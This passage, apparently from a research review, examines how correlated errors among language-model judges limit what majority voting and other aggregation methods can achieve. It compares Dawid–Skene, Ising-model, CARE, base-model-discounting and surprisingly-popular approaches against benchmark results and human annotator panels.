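The best single judge beats every aggregate on three of the four datasets, but identifying that judge requires gold labels. The real panel falls 7 to 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dropping any one of six judges made the majority vote more accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

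Item difficulty accounts for little of the shortfall. Grouping items into three difficulty levels explains 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, and using ten levels explains 13.5%. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, which keeps the judge's error rate but removes any link to the other judges' errors beyond shared difficulty. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

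Kohli concludes that the problem is correlated judges and that better aggregation can't solve it. Excluding the unstable correlation-based weights, no method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Unlike the oracle gap, this gap measures what independent judges would add, so no weighting of the real answers could be expected to close all of it. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible rule for these nine judges would be, so 11% could be a small or a large part of the achievable improvement.

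The gold-based accuracy weights are also a weak test of weighting. On MNLI the judges' accuracies run from 64% to 72%. If those accuracies are the weights, the five worst judges together outweigh the four best, so the weights can only break ties. Ties occurred on 11 MNLI items and four SNLI items and can't occur on the other two datasets, which is why this row nearly duplicates majority voting. The oracle's log-odds weights for three options would also only break ties on MNLI. With judges this similar, the usual oracle gives almost the same results as majority voting.

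### What the 22-point gap measures

The comparison with the simulated panel measures the accuracy lost to dependence only if the gold labels are right. Suppose nine judges always choose the better answer, but 30% of the gold labels on yes/no items are wrong. All nine are then marked wrong on the same items, so they count as one effective vote, and their majority has a measured accuracy of 70%. The majority of nine simulated judges who each err independently 30% of the time would score 90%. The wrong labels would cause the entire 20-point gap.

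Some of the shared mistakes in Kohli's data are probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. At least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and on 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the label that counts as correct. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel has only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clearer items and about two on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a vote of 100 people.

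The measure of difficulty is also debatable because it records what people disagree about, and models may get items wrong that people find easy. Using ten difficulty levels instead of three doubled the explained share, so the unexplained part still includes some difficulty. The boundary depends on how difficulty is defined. Rasch's model from test design allows an item to be so hard that competent workers usually get it wrong, and under that definition the 51 items are very hard for language models.

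### Other panels of language models

Choosing better models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. In Kohli's study, keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

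A panel can beat its best member even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling online shopping data, used 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36, which gives 2.6 effective votes. That panel beat every one of its judges. Whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how far that member is ahead of the rest.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) obtained small but consistent gains over majority voting by inferring each model's accuracy from how often the models agree, then applying log-odds weights. With four fairly strong models, the weighted vote scored 90.4% on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark, compared with 89.3% for majority voting and 91.0% for the best model. When predicting which of two replies is better, the weighted vote scored 73.7%, majority voting 72.2% and the best model 73.1%.

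Most of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. Ai and colleagues looked at the MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority voting was right on 17.2% of these, and the weights on 24.8%. The correct option can have at most two votes on such a question, so majority voting is right only when there is a two-two tie and the random tie-break picks the correct option. That implies ties on about 34% of these questions, of which the weights break roughly 72% correctly, compared with half for random tie-breaking. Better tie-breaking is useful, but it corrects few mistakes that a clear majority shares.

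### Modelling the links between judges

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* drops the independence assumption by borrowing a model from the physics of magnets. For yes/no items, it sets

P(votes | truth) ∝ exp( ∑ over judges of h × J + ∑ over pairs of W × J × J′ )

Each J is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and J and J′ are the votes of the two judges in a pair. A judge's h sets how readily that judge says yes, and a pair's W sets how strongly the two votes go together. If every W is zero, the judges are independent. The h values change with the true answer. If the W values stay the same whatever the true answer is, the pair terms cancel and the best rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for the dependence between judges. If the W values also change with the true answer, agreement between two judges is evidence beyond their individual votes.

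In a three-judge example, judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, and judge 2 usually votes against them. When the votes are no, yes, yes, a rule that knows every judge's error rates but assumes independence gives a 97% probability of yes, while the full model gives 4%. But such patterns are rare. The published probabilities for all eight vote patterns add up to an accuracy of 83.8% for the independence rule and 86.2% for the best rule.

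The first simulation has six independent judges, so no coupling is needed. When all the judges are strong, EM-estimated weights score 99.7%, against 99.5% for majority voting. In two mixed crowds that include judges who are worse than guessing, the EM weights score 72.6% and 61.1%, against 59.7% and 52.0% for majority voting.

In the next simulation, the judges influence one another. When the true answer is no, about 84% of them say no. When it is yes, nearly all of them vote the same way, usually yes but occasionally no. Near-unanimity is therefore a sign of yes, even when the judges all say no. A rule that assumes independence gets those items wrong however many judges vote. By the theorem, its eventual error is about 4% and 8% in the two simulated settings, while the error of the dependence-aware rule falls towards zero. The dependence-aware rule's cut-off is calculated from the simulation's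 own settings, and on a crowd that behaved differently, answering yes when every judge says no would be a serious mistake.

The work also tests six language models on three real tasks, without using the gold labels to fit the models:

| Task | Majority voting | Weighted vote, independence assumed | Ising, same W for both answers | Ising, separate W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
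| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary good? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The weighted vote is a version of the Dawid–Skene model, so modelling the links improves on that model by 7 to 8 points. These gains are much larger than those Kohli found for weights based on correlations, which suggests that the limit in that study isn't universal. However, the settings were tuned by hand for best performance, which an organiser couldn't do without gold labels.

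The full model also has many more parameters to estimate: 43 with six judges, against 13 under independence, and 157 with twelve. It represents dependence only between pairs of judges, and its theorems assume the correct parameters rather than ones estimated from data. Judges may agree because they are right or because they are linked, and the answers alone may not be enough to tell which.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a few hidden influences act on all the judges. One is the item's true quality, and others might be its length or style. The method estimates these influences from the correlations between judges' scores, then takes the strongest shared one to be quality. If the judges rewarded length more consistently than quality, the method would treat length as quality. A small set of human ratings can guard against this.

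Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on six classification and preference datasets, with 11 to 20 language models as judges. The version that splits the judges into three roughly independent groups beat both majority voting and Dawid–Skene on all six. The simpler version did worse than majority voting on three, including one where it scored 54.3% and the other version scored 69.5%. Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on three datasets but fell about 15 points behind it on two others, which is unusual because it rarely does much worse than majority voting on human answers.

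### One vote per base model

Developers often build several agents from the same language model by changing the prompt or giving it documents to consult. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) gives agents in such groups less weight. For example, each agent in a group of six gets a weight of 1/6, so the group counts as about one vote. The organiser can form the groups from knowledge of the base models, or by linking agents that agree more often than a chosen threshold.

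A one-coin Dawid–Skene model then applies these weights instead of counting each agent's vote in full. The first round is a weighted vote, and later rounds also estimate each agent's accuracy. Berti-Equille calls the method belief propagation, but it is a mean-field approximation, with simpler updates than the algorithm of Karger and colleagues.

The main test used 13 agents built on five base models. On 160 MMLU questions, the six agents based on Llama 3.2 were right 43% to 49% of the time, and the four based on Qwen 2.5 were right 76% to 83% of the time. The accuracies, averaged over 40 random test halves, include:

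| Method | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 62.4% | 65.0% | 84.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 50.0% | 55.1% | 84.0% |
| Log-odds weights from agreement (Ai and colleagues) | 58.7% | 55.3% | 85.2% |
| CARE, simpler version | 58.0% | 68.3% | 85.9% |
| One vote per base model | 71.6% | 58.6% | 87.9% |
| Groups found from agreement, fixed threshold | 71.6% | 61.5% | 83.2% |
| Best agent, chosen with gold labels | 82.3% | 80.1% | 90.5% |

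TruthfulQA uses popular misconceptions as wrong answers, and ARC has school-level reasoning questions. MMLU is the only benchmark where any method of combining the agents' answers beat majority voting by a statistically significant margin. On a larger set of 10,000 MMLU questions, giving each base model one vote still beat majority voting, 70.7% to 67.4%.

Dawid–Skene failed on MMLU because it gave too much weight to the largest group, the six Llama agents. Its answers matched that group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and that answer was right only 47% of the time. It also ranked the agents in almost the reverse of their true order. The same code worked well on 13 simulated agents with independent errors, where it scored 99.2% against 97.8% for majority voting, so dependence between the agents' errors caused the failure on MMLU.

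The discount usually helps only when the largest group is not the most accurate one. Berti-Equille tried 713 smaller pools of agents on each benchmark. In random MMLU pools whose largest group was not the most accurate, one vote per base model beat majority voting 98% of the time. When the largest group was the most accurate, it lost 84% of the time. When Berti-Equille added ten slightly altered copies of the strongest agent, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 61% to 81%, while that of the discounted vote stayed at about 71%. Two statistics that need no gold labels failed to predict which case a pool belonged to.

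Grouping by base model would also do little for Kohli's panel. The error correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Counting each family once would leave seven votes that still share many errors. Berti-Equille found that grouping by shared mistakes, measured against the current estimated answers, fails when the group is the majority, because its wrong answers then become the estimated answers and no longer count as mistakes.

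A few gold labels can help more than a better estimator. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 labelled MMLU questions gave 80.5% accuracy, against 71.1% for one vote per base model, and five labels were enough to beat that vote. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that using a small labelled set to adjust the whole panel's outputs to match the labels usually works better than using it to keep only the most accurate judges. The two findings don't contradict each other, because that paper measures how good the panel's probabilities are, while Berti-Equille counts correct answers.

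### Do people err together as well?

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators provide 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI, about twice as many as the nine models, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to language models. But the comparison favours people for two reasons. Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's pool of 100, which hides any tendency of two particular annotators to answer alike. The gold labels also come from that pool, so when most people misread a sentence, their mistake becomes the gold label and the models that read it correctly are marked wrong.

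Human answers scored against other gold labels look much less independent. On the emotion scores in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, averaging ten workers divided the typical squared error by only 2.6. By this measure, the ten were equivalent to 2.6 independent workers, close to the figures for the language models. Flaws in the gold scores may explain some of the shared error, as they may for Kohli's judges.

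An organiser can also create dependence between workers through the payment rules. *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory* (2013) models workers whose rewards depend on their peers' answers. In its calculations for items with eight options, positive correlation between workers lowers accuracy, while negative correlation raises it because the workers' errors tend to cancel. The formula for effective votes behaves the same way, so three workers with an average error correlation of −0.1 count as 3.75 votes.

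Some estimators for human crowds allow for shared mistakes. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes one called EBCC, which divides each true answer into several hidden subtypes. For example, one subtype of cat photographs might be cats that look like foxes, which many workers mislabel in the same way. The subtypes capture the correlation between workers' answers, so the model doesn't need a separate number for every pair of workers. This matters on platforms where most pairs label few of the same items.

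The surprisingly popular rule can also recover the correct answer when most of the crowd believes the same wrong one, such as that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In its original form, each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say. People who answer Philadelphia expect most others to agree, and people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many to say Philadelphia. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than the crowd predicted, and the rule selects it.

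Ai and colleagues adapted this rule to language models by estimating the predictions from past agreement. In their simulation with four independent agents and yes/no items, the adapted rule was right 79.9% of the time, against 85.1% for majority voting. Independent agents share no misconception for the rule to correct, so the result doesn't show how the rule would do on questions that mislead most models. The adapted rule also lacks the information that people's own predictions add to the table of answers in the original version.
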